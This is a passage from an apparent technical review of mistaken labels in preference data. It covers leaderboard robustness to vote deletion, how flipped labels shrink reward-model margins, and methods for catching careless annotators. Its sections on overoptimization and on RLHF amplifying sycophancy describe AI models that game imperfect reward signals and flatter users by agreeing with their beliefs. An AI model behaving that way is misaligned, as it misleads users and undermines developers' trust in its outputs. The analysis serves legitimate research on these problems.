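Arena's confidence intervals already show readers which models are nearly tied, so Huang and colleagues repeated their search with a ranking that uses the intervals. In this ranking, a model ranks below another only if its whole interval lies below the other's, and several models can share first place. Changing which models shared first place took 29 deletions on Chatbot Arena, 125 on Vision Arena, 160 on WebDev Arena and 92 on MT-bench.

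Most of these changes are smaller than a change of leader. On Chatbot Arena, Vision Arena and Search Arena, another model joined the group in first place. On WebDev Arena, a model that had held first place alone had to share it. A model can join the group as soon as its interval touches the leader's, which probably explains why Search Arena needed only 25 deletions, compared with 61 to change the leader in the ordinary ranking.

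Oyarhoseini and colleagues set a stricter test, requiring the lower-ranked of two neighboring models to end up so far ahead that their intervals no longer overlapped. On average, this took about 13 times as many changes as just swapping their order. On Chatbot Arena, it meant deleting 19 votes instead of two, or reversing 12 instead of one. But these figures are for the models in 22nd and 23rd place, so they don't show how hard it would be to overturn the leader this way.

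A confidence interval shows how much a score could vary by chance, depending on which votes were collected. Some of those votes push the score up and others push it down, so their effects partly cancel out. A worst-case deletion removes only votes that push the score in the same direction, so their effects add up.

Broderick and colleagues express the difference with two thresholds for the signal-to-noise ratio. With $N$ observations, a result is statistically significant when the ratio exceeds $1.96/\sqrt{N}$, which falls towards zero as $N$ grows. Someone can reverse the result by deleting a share $\alpha$ of the data when the ratio is below a second threshold, which depends on $\alpha$ and on how the influence is spread across observations. This second threshold settles at a fixed value as $N$ grows. If the influences follow a normal distribution, that value is about 0.027 for a share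 of 1%.

With 57,477 observations, the threshold for a significant ratio is about 0.008. A result with a ratio of 0.02 would be almost five standard errors from zero. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce it, but deleting a well-chosen 1% of the data could still reverse it.

The same thing happens if A and B keep their win rates of 70.0% and 70.1% against C while the number of votes grows:

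| Votes per model | 95% margin on the difference | A's losses to delete | Share of A's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.0 points | 2 | 0.20% |
| 100,000 | ±0.40 points | 143 | 0.14% |
| 10,000,000 | ±0.04 points | 14,266 | 0.14% |

With 1,000 votes each, B's lead of 0.1 points is much smaller than the margin of error and means almost nothing. With ten million votes each, the lead is 2.5 times the margin, so B really is slightly better by this measure. The number of losses to delete grows with the number of votes, but their share hardly changes after the first row, where rounding up to two whole votes makes it higher. The share stays about the same because it depends on the size of the lead, which is 0.1 points however many votes there are.

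A large number of votes therefore protects well against random mistakes. If 1% of the votes in the last row flip at random, the difference between the two models typically changes by about 450 votes, while B leads by 10,000. Mistakes that favor one side, such as votes for the longer answer, don't cancel out. If voters who preferred A had chosen C by mistake in just over 0.1% of A's votes, the ranking would have A and B in the wrong order.

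## What mistaken labels do to reward models and trained models

Researchers study how mistaken labels affect training by flipping some labels on purpose, training a model on the altered data, and measuring how much worse it performs. Their results seem to conflict. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets, and the reward models kept more than 90% of their accuracy in 13 of 16 tests. But in *When Human Preferences Flip*, a language model trained with DPO beat its own starting version 87% of the time with the original labels and only 34% of the time when 10% of the labels were flipped.

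The two studies measured different things. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which a reward model gives the higher score to the response that people chose. It doesn't measure the margin between the two scores or the quality of what a language model writes after training.

### Accuracy and margin in Wu's experiment

Wu trained 56 reward models on HH-RLHF, using 160,800 comparisons for training and 8,552 for testing. Thirty-five of the models were versions of DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters, and 21 were versions of Gemma-2-2B, which has two billion. In most runs, Wu flipped 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels at random. The test labels stayed the same in every run.

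Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. With 50% flipped, the labels contain no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points to the level of guessing.

The average margin shrank much faster. Wu fitted a curve to the results and estimated that flipping 16.3% of labels halves the margin for DeBERTa, while Gemma's margin halves at 32.6%. The Gemma figure is less certain because Wu tested no flip rate between 30% and 50%.

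Under the flip-rate formula, flipping 25% of labels at least halves every score gap, and large gaps halve at lower flip rates. DeBERTa's result fits that limit, but Gemma kept more of its margin than the formula allows. Wu suggests that larger networks may tolerate more noise, but comparing these two can't show whether size is the reason, because they also differ in design.

A small change in accuracy can also result from larger changes that mostly cancel out. With 10% of labels flipped, the reward model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these differences would have occurred without the flipped labels, since two networks trained on identical labels also rank some pairs differently.

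### Why accuracy falls so little

Randomly flipping fewer than 50% of labels doesn't reverse a majority, but it does raise the number of votes needed to detect it, so the effect is much like shrinking the dataset. At a flip rate of 30%, a close comparison needs 6.25 times as many votes, and Wu's 160,800 comparisons are about as informative as 25,700 unflipped ones.

Losing that much data can reduce accuracy only slightly. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, from a dataset of summaries, that doubling the data raises accuracy by about 1.1 points. At that rate, randomly flipping 10% of labels would lower accuracy by 0.7 points, flipping 20% by 1.6 and flipping 30% by 2.9, somewhat less than Wu found.

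Wrong labels in the test set make the damage look smaller than it is. If 20% of test labels are wrong, a reward model that loses ten points of true accuracy appears to lose six, because some of its new mistakes match mistakes in the labels. At that error rate, Wu's 4.5-point loss would be a true loss of 7.5 points.

HH-RLHF probably does contain many wrong labels. Its annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, from which Wu infers that 10% to 15% of the labels were wrong before the experiment began. Honest differences of opinion make the real figure hard to know. If it was 20%, flipping another 16.3% at random would make about 30% of the labels wrong:

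$$0.2 \times 0.837 + 0.8 \times 0.163 \approx 0.30$$

The total is less than 36.3% because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. For Gemma's 32.6%, the same calculation gives about 40%. Wu's two figures describe how much extra noise halves the margin, so a developer can't use them as a limit on the wrong labels in a dataset.

Shen and colleagues report accuracy as a percentage of its peak, which makes reward models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gets half of all pairs right. In their worst case, a seven-billion-parameter reward model based on Llama 2 kept 78.9% of its peak accuracy on HH-RLHF. If the peak was 70%, accuracy fell to about 55%, and the model lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Keeping 95% of the same peak would leave accuracy at 66.5%, a loss of less than a fifth of that advantage.

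They also found the shrinkage that Wu measured. As they flipped more labels, the reward models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%. This made some predictions more realistic, because the models had been overconfident. On UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model, the typical error in the predicted probabilities fell from 0.183 to 0.086 when they flipped 30% of the labels.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a similar test on a newer reward model, based on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it on preferences from HelpSteer2 with seven grades, from −3 to +3, and replaced some of the grades with random ones. A random grade isn't always a flip. It favors the wrong response three times in seven and is a tie one time in seven, so the share of reversed labels is much lower than the share replaced:

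| Grades replaced | Labels reversed | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% |

RewardBench is a standard set of test pairs on which guessing scores 50%. The four-point loss in the second row could be chance. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved grades by a single step, which never reverses a preference, accuracy varied between 80.8% and 84.6% with no clear pattern. On another test set, RM-Bench, replacing 25% of the grades did no harm. The later rows show a real decline, but the training method used the grades, so an ordinary reward model might respond differently.

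### Flipping the closest and the clearest pairs

In some runs, Wu chose which 30% of the labels to flip. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, while flipping those with the smallest margins nearly destroyed it in both networks. DeBERTa reversed its ranking on 23% of test pairs when Wu flipped the clearest pairs and on 40% with the closest, almost as high as the 44% that resulted from flipping half of all labels at random. Wu concludes that mistakes in close comparisons do the most damage, which would be a problem because people are probably most likely to make mistakes there.

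This result is hard to reconcile with the Bradley–Terry model, under which flipping the clearest pairs should do more harm than flipping close ones. Reversing every vote changes a response's share by 10 percentage points if careful people split 55 to 45, but by 80 points if they split 90 to 10.

One possible explanation is that Wu sorted the pairs by margin rather than by how much annotators disagreed. A network may give two responses similar scores because it hasn't learned what separates them, even if people find the choice easy. Flipping the labels on such pairs would teach it the wrong preference. But 70% of the labels, including the clearest, were unchanged, so it is surprising that so little of the signal remained.

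Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained language models with DPO and found no sign of the effect Wu reported. Mistakes concentrated in close comparisons did about as much harm as the same number of randomly flipped labels. Wu's finding needs to be replicated on other datasets before developers rely on it.

### Best-of-N selection

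The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one.

Wu used Gemma-3n-E4B to write 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Wu then used each reward model to select the highest-scoring response from the first one alone, from two, four, and so on up to all 64, and scored the selected responses with a reference reward model trained on the original labels. Selecting with the reward model trained on unflipped labels raised the reference score by 0.335. The gain shrank as Wu flipped more labels and was effectively zero at 50%.

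The reward models' own scores kept rising with N even at 50%. This is bound to happen, because the best score among 64 responses can't be lower than the best among 32 of them. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 will be about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, even if the scores are unrelated to quality. A developer who watched only those scores would wrongly conclude that the responses were steadily improving.

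The zero gain at 50% is also unsurprising, since those labels contained no information. The decline at lower flip rates matters more for real datasets, but Wu's reference model measures it poorly. Wu trained that model on the same HH-RLHF labels, so it would reward any fault those labels encourage, such as needless length. The gain of 0.335 shows agreement between two reward models trained on the same data, but people might not have liked the chosen responses better.

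*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) treated the scores of a large reward model, trained on human preferences, as the truth. This large model labelled the training pairs for much smaller reward models and later scored the responses that those models picked. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels.

Picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set helps at first, but a larger set is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates. Past some point, the true quality of the chosen response can fall while its score still rises, which researchers call overoptimization. Coste and colleagues tested sets of up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Picking by the average score of five reward models avoided this decline when the labels were correct, but not when 25% of them were flipped.

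The 25% error rate was chosen because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. It is probably too high, since two annotators who each make independent errors 15% of the time would already disagree about 25% of the time.

Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always the best choice for best-of-N, however small the margins. Mistaken labels therefore do harm here by putting responses in the wrong order, not by shrinking the margins alone.

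### A shrunken reward and the starting model

RLHF also uses the size of the rewards. The ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of the pull towards the starting model. Only the ratio $r/\beta$ matters, so halving every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The trained model stays closer to the starting model and improves less, but it doesn't learn to prefer anything bad.

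Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give response A or response B, and 90% of careful people prefer A. Flipping 10% of the labels reduces the reward gap between A and B from 2.20 to 1.52. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model then gives A 82% of the time instead of 90%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives A more than 99.9% of the time with or without the flips.

A developer can compensate for uniform shrinkage by lowering $\beta$ or multiplying all the rewards by a constant. Random flips shrink large gaps more than small ones, so this only partly corrects for them. Multiplying by 1.45 restores the gap of 2.20, but a true gap of 5.0 ends up at only 3.1. The training signal against a terrible response is then weaker than it should be.

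Small differences in reward also slow training. Reinforcement learning compares the rewards of the model's responses, so the model learns little when they all score about the same. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the rewards across the starting model's responses. Halving all the rewards cuts $V$ to a quarter, which raises this minimum by about 60%.

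Researchers compared several reward models by using each to train a language model of 2.8 billion parameters. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave the responses similar scores, with a variance of only 0.11. The others had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 but correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own responses. Over six passes through the prompts, the language model improved more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with the less accurate ones.

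Accuracy still matters. In longer runs, true quality stopped improving sooner under the inaccurate reward models and sometimes fell. Razin and colleagues put all the reward models on the same scale before training, which would cancel any uniform shrinkage, so their result applies to uneven shrinkage.

### Language models trained on flipped labels

Gao and colleagues measured the quality of the final model directly. They trained small language models with DPO to summarise Reddit posts and to act as assistants. They used a much larger reward model to supply the correct labels and to measure how often each trained model beat its starting version.

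Up to a flip rate of 30%, each increase of ten percentage points lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Trained models still won more than half the time at a flip rate of 45%, and their win rate fell below half only when the labels were random.

The growing need for data would produce a curve of this shape. A close comparison needs about six times the usual number of votes at a flip rate of 30%, 25 times at 40%, and 100 times at 45%.

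*When Human Preferences Flip* cites the 30-point loss without mentioning that it applies only at very high flip rates. Real datasets may well have lower flip rates, where each additional flip does less damage. Gao and colleagues put the error rate of human votes in MT-Bench at 19% to 37%, but those figures are how often two people disagreed, which overstates how often they made mistakes.

Gao and colleagues also tried raising $\beta$, hoping that a stronger pull towards the starting model would limit the damage. This generally didn't help and sometimes made the results worse, which makes sense if random flips already act like a larger $\beta$.

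*When Human Preferences Flip* found a much less regular pattern. It reversed every pair of a certain kind, using a fixed rule based on features of the responses, such as length. The table shows the results for a one-billion-parameter language model trained with DPO. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's data in which the chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart.

| Labels flipped | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate |
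|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 61.8% | 60.1% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 58.6% | 56.4% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 21.1% | 55.4% | 64.7% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

Ranking accuracy was a poor predictor of the trained model's quality in both datasets. On HH_Golden, a model that still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly wrote responses that lost to its starting version's about two thirds of the time. On UltraFeedback, a model that ranked pairs barely better than chance won 64% of the time.

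Part of the damage on HH_Golden may come from how DPO weights each pair. When a model already favors the right response by a gap of 5, a flipped pair changes the model about 148 times as strongly as a correct one. If 10% of such pairs are flipped, their combined effect is initially 16 times that of the other 90%, so training shrinks the gap to 2.2. That explains the smaller gap, but not why the model became worse than its starting version.

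The high win rates on UltraFeedback should also be read with caution, because a language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the responses. If the flips taught the model a style that DeepSeek-V3 rates highly, the win rate would stay high whether or not people liked the responses. Results for two larger models on UltraFeedback were more regular, with the win rate falling from 63% to 56% for one and from 46% to 35% for the other when the flip rate rose from 20% to 40%.

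There is less evidence from full reinforcement learning. Pan and colleagues trained reward models on data with some labels flipped, then used them to train two language models. Replacing ordinary reward-model training with their noise-resistant method raised the language models' safety scores by about one to five points. This suggests that the flipped labels had lowered the scores by at least that much, although the method might also have helped with correct labels.

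### Mistakes that a model learns as preferences

Random flips weaken a preference, while mistakes that follow a feature of the response create a new one. Suppose two responses are equally good, but one is longer. Random flips leave the vote at 50 to 50, so the reward model learns to score them equally. If 20% of voters always pick the longer response and the rest split evenly, the longer response gets 60% of the votes, and the reward model learns to score it 0.41 higher.

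Training can then amplify this small difference. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response, the trained model gives the longer one 60% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 69% with $\beta = 0.5$, the value that Gao and colleagues used. With $\beta = 0.1$, it gives the longer one 98% of the time, even though only a fifth of voters took the shortcut.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia, 2026) studies this process for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that people are more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), training moves the model toward or away from agreeing with users depending on how agreement and reward are correlated in the starting model's own responses.

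For a small amount of training, the size of the change is easy to calculate. Let $q$ be the share of the starting model's responses that agree with the user. Then

$$\text{change in } q \approx \frac{q(1-q)}{\beta}\,\left(\bar r_{\text{agree}} - \bar r_{\text{other}}\right)$$

where the two terms in brackets are the average rewards of responses that agree and of all the others. If a quarter of responses agree, their average reward is 0.4 higher and $\beta$ is 1, the share rises by about 7.5 percentage points, from 25% to 32.5%. Voters don't need to favor agreement in every case, because only the difference in average reward matters. If agreeing responses are also more accurate on average, the same formula applies, and part of the increase may be desirable.

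Random flips can also make a reward model rely more on length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Random flips are unrelated to length, so a likelier explanation is that a network can detect length easily but needs more correct labels to learn subtler qualities.

At 50%, the correlation between score and length fell back to 0.15 as the scores bunched together, but the rank correlation was 0.39. Wu describes these scores as ordered by length, although a rank correlation of 0.39 leaves most of the order unexplained.

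Lowering $\beta$, the usual remedy when rewards look too small, strengthens the effect of everything the reward model has learned, including shortcuts such as a preference for long or agreeable answers. Raising $\beta$ weakens those preferences but also loses some of the improvement that the correct votes would have produced. In Coste and colleagues' runs with 25% of labels flipped, preventing overoptimization with a single reward model required a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the quality of the trained model.

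## Finding careless annotators and wrong labels

A company that wants cleaner data can look for careless annotators or for wrong labels. Checking annotators works best when each one casts many votes, as paid annotators do. Checking labels works without knowing who voted, but it needs a second estimate of which response is better, usually from a reward model.

### Gold questions

A gold question is an attention check in the form of an ordinary comparison. If every careful person would get it right, an annotator with attention rate $\eta$ answers correctly with probability $(1+\eta)/2$. That is 95% for an attention rate of 0.9 and 85% for 0.7. The two scores are so close that luck decides a short test:

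| Gold questions | Mistakes allowed | Pass rate at $\eta = 0.9$ | Pass rate at $\eta = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 60% | 20% |
| 20 | 1 | 74% | 18% |
| 50 | 4 | 90% | 11% |
| 100 | 9 | 97% | 6% |

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* recommends between a few tens and a hundred golden questions. For this pair of attention rates, only the upper end of that range is reliable.

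The table's figures also hold only if nobody could reasonably dispute the answers. If careful people give the expected answer only 90% of the time, the two scores become 86% and 78%, and the company needs about 245 questions to keep both kinds of error near 5%. If careful people split 60 to 40, it needs about 6,600 questions.

The questions therefore need clear answers, and Liu and colleagues use a reward model to find pairs that have them. The model estimates the chance that a person would prefer A, and the company picks the pairs with estimates furthest from 50%. Human experts can then remove doubtful pairs. On most of six datasets of human votes, the model matched the human label over 90% of the time for the tenth of pairs with the most extreme estimates. The questions also look like ordinary work because they come from the data that annotators are already judging.

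A hasty reader can answer very clear questions correctly but do much worse on ordinary pairs. Someone who always picks the longer response will also pass if the better response is usually longer.

Annotators can also learn to spot gold questions, most easily those that contain an instruction, such as "Please select the first option". Liu and colleagues tested this kind and gold questions that were real comparisons on 90 Prolific workers. They compared workers who got every gold question right with those who missed at least one. The gap in accuracy on ordinary questions was larger when the gold questions were real comparisons. Part of that gap could reflect taste, since someone who disagrees with the reward model about gold questions may also disagree with the usual answers elsewhere.

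Liu and colleagues warn that annotators can exploit a small set of gold questions. If each ordinary comparison gets one vote but everyone sees the same 20 gold questions, two annotators who compare notes can tell that any question they have both seen is gold. If the company instead draws each person's 20 gold questions at random from a pool of 1,000, two annotators will share fewer than one gold question on average.

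### Repeated questions

A company can do without known answers by checking whether annotators agree with themselves. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues set out the procedure:

1. Draw some of the annotator's comparisons at random and put each into her workload twice.
2. Record how often her two answers match.
3. Decide from the match rate whether her attention rate is acceptable. The company might want 95% and penalise anything below 80%.

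Their formula gives the match rate as $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the chance that a careful person is unsure enough to guess the second time. Telling an $\eta$ of 0.9 from one of 0.7 takes about 90 repeated questions if $\delta$ is zero, the same as with perfect gold questions, and about 245 if $\delta$ is 0.2.

The formula allows only one lapse per pair of answers. If lapses on the two occasions are independent, the probability that both answers are attentive is $\eta^2$. An annotator with an attention rate of 0.9 would then appear to have a rate of 0.81, and a company that wanted 0.95 could penalise her unfairly. But the gap between good and bad annotators would also be wider, so about 56 repeats would be enough to tell 0.9 from 0.7 when $\delta$ is zero.

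The usual alternative is to have an expert judge some of the same pairs. The annotator matches the expert with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{c}\,\eta$. The term $\bar{c}$ is the average of $4(p-\tfrac{1}{2})(p_e-\tfrac{1}{2})$, where $p$ and $p_e$ are the chances that a careful annotator and an expert prefer A. Liu and colleagues show that repeated questions give more information per check when $1-\delta$ is larger than $\bar{c}$.

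Suppose 75% of careful annotators and 75% of experts prefer A. Then $\bar{c}$ is 0.25, and the company needs about 4,150 expert checks to tell 0.9 from 0.7. If $\delta$ is 0.2, it needs only 245 repeats.

That advantage depends on why annotators split 75 to 25. If three quarters of them always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, each person gives the same answer when asked again, and $\delta$ is zero. But if every annotator chooses A 75% of the time, she gives the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time. Then $1-\delta$ is also 0.25, and repeating questions is no better than asking an expert.

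Liu and colleagues estimated how many expert checks were needed on four real datasets. On three of them, even an ideal test, given how people in general would split on each pair, needed 100 to 500 checks. That is a large share of the work for an annotator who casts 1,000 votes a week. Repeated questions did better over a wide range of sample sizes, but Liu and colleagues assumed values of $\delta$ instead of measuring it.

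The real value could be much higher than they expect. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people matched their earlier choices 68% of the time. If they were paying full attention, $1-\delta$ was only 0.36, and a company would need about 1,900 repeats.

Repeating questions also doesn't catch annotators who follow a consistent shortcut, such as picking the longer response. It catches an annotator who always picks the response on the left only if the company swaps the order of the responses, because she then contradicts her earlier choice every time.

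### Paying for measured quality

If careful work earns no more than careless work, annotators have a reason to hurry. Liu and colleagues study how to change this incentive using a principal–agent model, which economists commonly use when an employer can't see how hard someone works. The company announces how pay will depend on the checks, and the annotator then chooses the attention rate that suits her best.

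They compare two pay rules with an ideal case in which the company can see annotators' attention directly. One rule adds a fixed bonus for passing a test, and the other raises pay in proportion to the average score on the checks. With $n$ checks, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the bonus and as $1/n$ under proportional pay. No pay rule can shrink it faster than $1/n$. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the loss by about 56% with a bonus and 75% with proportional pay.

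The bonus does worse because an annotator gains nothing by scoring above the pass mark. As the test becomes more precise, she can aim closer to the mark and still expect to pass. Earlier theoretical work found a much faster improvement for bonuses, but it assumed that workers could choose only from a fixed list of effort levels and so could not reduce their effort slightly.

These results concern how quickly the loss falls, so a company can't use them to determine which rule is cheaper with 50 checks. The model also assumes that an inattentive annotator guesses at random. An annotator paid a bonus for consistency could instead pick the longer response every time and earn the full bonus with little effort. Gold questions in which the longer response is clearly worse would make that strategy less profitable.

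### Estimating reliability and answers together

When several people judge the same comparisons, a company can estimate how reliable each of them is without any known answers. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979, for cases where doctors' records of the same patient disagree. It starts from a provisional set of answers, such as the majority votes, and repeats two steps:

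- Estimate each person's accuracy from how often she gives the provisional answer.
- Work out the answers again, giving more weight to people with higher accuracy.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal judge the same 20 comparisons. They all agree on 10, Ann is outvoted on one, Ben on two and Cal on seven. Their accuracies measured against the majority are 95%, 90% and 65%.

In the comparison where Ann chose A while Ben and Cal chose B, the chance of these three votes is $0.95 \times 0.10 \times 0.35$, or 0.033, if A is right and $0.05 \times 0.90 \times 0.65$, or 0.029, if B is right. A now has a 53% probability of being right, although two of the three annotators chose B. The next round lowers the accuracy estimates for Ben and Cal, and the probability of A rises to 61%.

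The full method gives each annotator a table, called a confusion matrix, that records how often she gives each possible answer for each correct answer. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses these tables for preference votes. It averages each annotator's rates of correct answers into a reliability score, then trains on the most probable preference for each comparison and drops probable ties. The paper argues that this doesn't penalise annotators for receiving ambiguous comparisons, but the protection is only partial because the tables don't record how close each comparison is.

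Crowd-BT, which Xi Chen and three colleagues introduced in 2013, combines the same idea with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each annotator $k$ her own flip rate $\varepsilon_k$:

$$P(k \text{ votes for A}) = (1-2\varepsilon_k)\,\sigma(s_A - s_B) + \varepsilon_k$$

The analyst fits the scores and flip rates together. If an annotator often votes for the weaker of two very unequal competitors, her estimated flip rate rises and her votes count for less. If the rate exceeds one half, her vote for one competitor counts as evidence for the other. Reversing every score and replacing each $\varepsilon_k$ with $1-\varepsilon_k$ would fit the votes equally well, so the analyst must also assume that most annotators are right more often than wrong. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) takes a similar approach, learning rewards and worker reliability jointly from pairwise comparisons.

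Both methods need different annotators to judge the same comparisons. With only one vote per comparison, the Dawid–Skene method can't tell an excellent annotator from a poor one, because there are no other answers to compare with hers. Paying for three votes on each comparison solves this but triples the cost. On Arena, each visitor writes a prompt and receives new responses, so two people almost never judge the same pair.

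For a while, Arena's video comparisons let several people vote on the same pair, which LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* described in August 2025 as a first for the platform. The comparisons ran on the chat service Discord, where other members could see the results. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records in March 2026 that the platform limited voting to the prompt's author after moving the comparisons to its own website.

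Crowd-BT can work with less overlap, because people who see different responses may still judge the same models. But it needs many votes from each person, and Arena's early users cast fewer than three on average. Suppose 10% of visitors vote at random, the rest vote carefully, and each casts three votes between models with a score gap of 2.2. A visitor who picks the weaker model all three times has about a 93% chance of being a random voter, but only one random voter in eight will do that. The chance is only 15% for a visitor who picks the weaker model exactly once.

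After 30 votes, a random voter would have picked the weaker model about 15 times and a careful voter about three times, so they would be easy to tell apart. But when the score gap is only 0.2, a careful voter picks the weaker model 45% of the time, and it takes about 1,100 votes to distinguish the two voters.

### Arena's filters

Arena's published filters remove several kinds of unwanted votes, most of which have little to do with whether voters were paying attention. Since July 2025, the platform has capped the number of votes it keeps on the most repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the user tries to find out which model is answering, and these account for less than 4%.

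Arena's filter most relevant to carelessness, which dates from September 2025, removes votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". Arena describes these votes as arbitrary and not based on the quality of the responses. The announcement leaves out how the test works and how many votes it removes. According to Zhao and colleagues, an earlier version compared the ratings from each network address with the historical pattern. Arena releases only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can't easily check how many careless voters the filter misses or how many careful ones it removes.

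In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently to all votes and reported that the rankings hardly changed. There may have been few careless votes left to remove, or the filters may miss most of them. The removed votes may also have been random, in which case including them had mostly shrunk the score gaps without changing the order.

In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of its single-model chats into comparisons between two models. In these votes, users favored the response on the left. Arena added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit to account for this average preference. The term corrects the scores but doesn't identify the people who clicked left out of habit.

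Some platforms try to prevent careless votes instead. TTS Arena, where visitors compare two computer-generated voices, unlocks voting only after they have listened to enough of each clip. According to TTS Arena's *Voting* page, it also requires an account at least 30 days old. A text platform could also delay voting until a response has been on screen for some time, but this is weaker evidence of reading than playback is of listening.

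### Committees of reward models

A company can still check a label when it has only one vote per comparison and little information about who cast it. Yeh and colleagues did this for HH-RLHF with their committee of eight reward models. They flipped every label that all eight contradicted. In the harmlessness data, they removed comparisons where five to seven models contradicted the label, because both responses in those comparisons were often bad. They kept everything else. By their figures, this flips about 7% of the dataset and removes about 8%.

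Yeh and colleagues then trained one language model on the cleaned data and another on the original data, and had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers to 100 prompts. The model trained on cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time, which is a weaker result than a 77% win rate. They also report that accuracy at predicting preferences rose from 72% to 83%, but they tested each model on its own version of the data, and the cleaned version probably contained fewer labels that were hard to predict.

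*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. The most successful method used six reward models and removed a comparison when more than half of them contradicted the label. The table shows how a separate reward model scored the responses of language models trained on each version of the data. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model, so its row is weak evidence about human mistakes.

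| Dataset | Original labels | Suspect labels removed | Suspect labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing suspect labels worked better than flipping them on all four datasets, and on three of the datasets flipping was worse than doing nothing. To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 comparisons that the committee had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any information about them. Neither response to these prompts was much good, so reversing the label didn't help. Some of the flagged labels were correct, and flipping them made them wrong.

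The gains from removal are also less consistent than they appear in the table. When Yeh and Li removed only the PKU-SafeRLHF labels that all six reward models contradicted, the score fell from 6.32 to 3.27. These are the most suspect labels, and the majority rule also removes them, yet it raised the score to 8.48. This reversal suggests that results vary a lot between training runs. With another training method, CPO, the majority rule lowered the score on HelpSteer2 from 6.92 to 4.31.

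Better results after filtering don't prove that the filter found wrong labels. Another method in the same benchmark ignored the labels and kept the 6,000 most complex prompts. On HH-RLHF, the model trained on those prompts won or tied 76% of the time against the model trained on the full data, compared with 70.5% for the committee's majority rule. Yeh and Li acknowledge they can't measure how many correct labels a method removes, because no one knows the right answer for every comparison.

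### Errors or minority views?

Reward models learn what most people prefer, so a committee of them will also flag sincere votes from people with less common tastes. Suppose 70% of careful people prefer A and 30% prefer B. If the committee correctly predicts that A is more popular, it will flag every vote for B, although none is a mistake. Removing those votes makes the preference for A look unanimous. This kind of cleaning therefore exaggerates the fitted score gaps, whereas random errors shrink them.

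The tests above would probably not reveal this problem, because GPT-4o and the separate reward model also tend to favor popular answers and would give higher scores to a language model that had lost the minority's preferences. In Yeh and colleagues' sample, 36% of the votes that both the committee and most of the new annotators contradicted were not plain labelling mistakes. Flipping every label that all eight models contradict therefore changes many votes that people may have meant.

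Methods that score annotators have the same weakness. If a careful annotator prefers short answers and disagrees with the majority on 40% of comparisons, the Dawid–Skene method would put her accuracy at about 60%, the same as for someone who guesses on 80% of the pairs. If most other annotators have an accuracy of 95%, her vote would count for about a seventh as much as one of theirs.

Zhao and colleagues object to filtering votes on subjective prompts mainly because a careless vote and a sincere but unusual one look alike. A filter based on agreement could have removed their four careful students.

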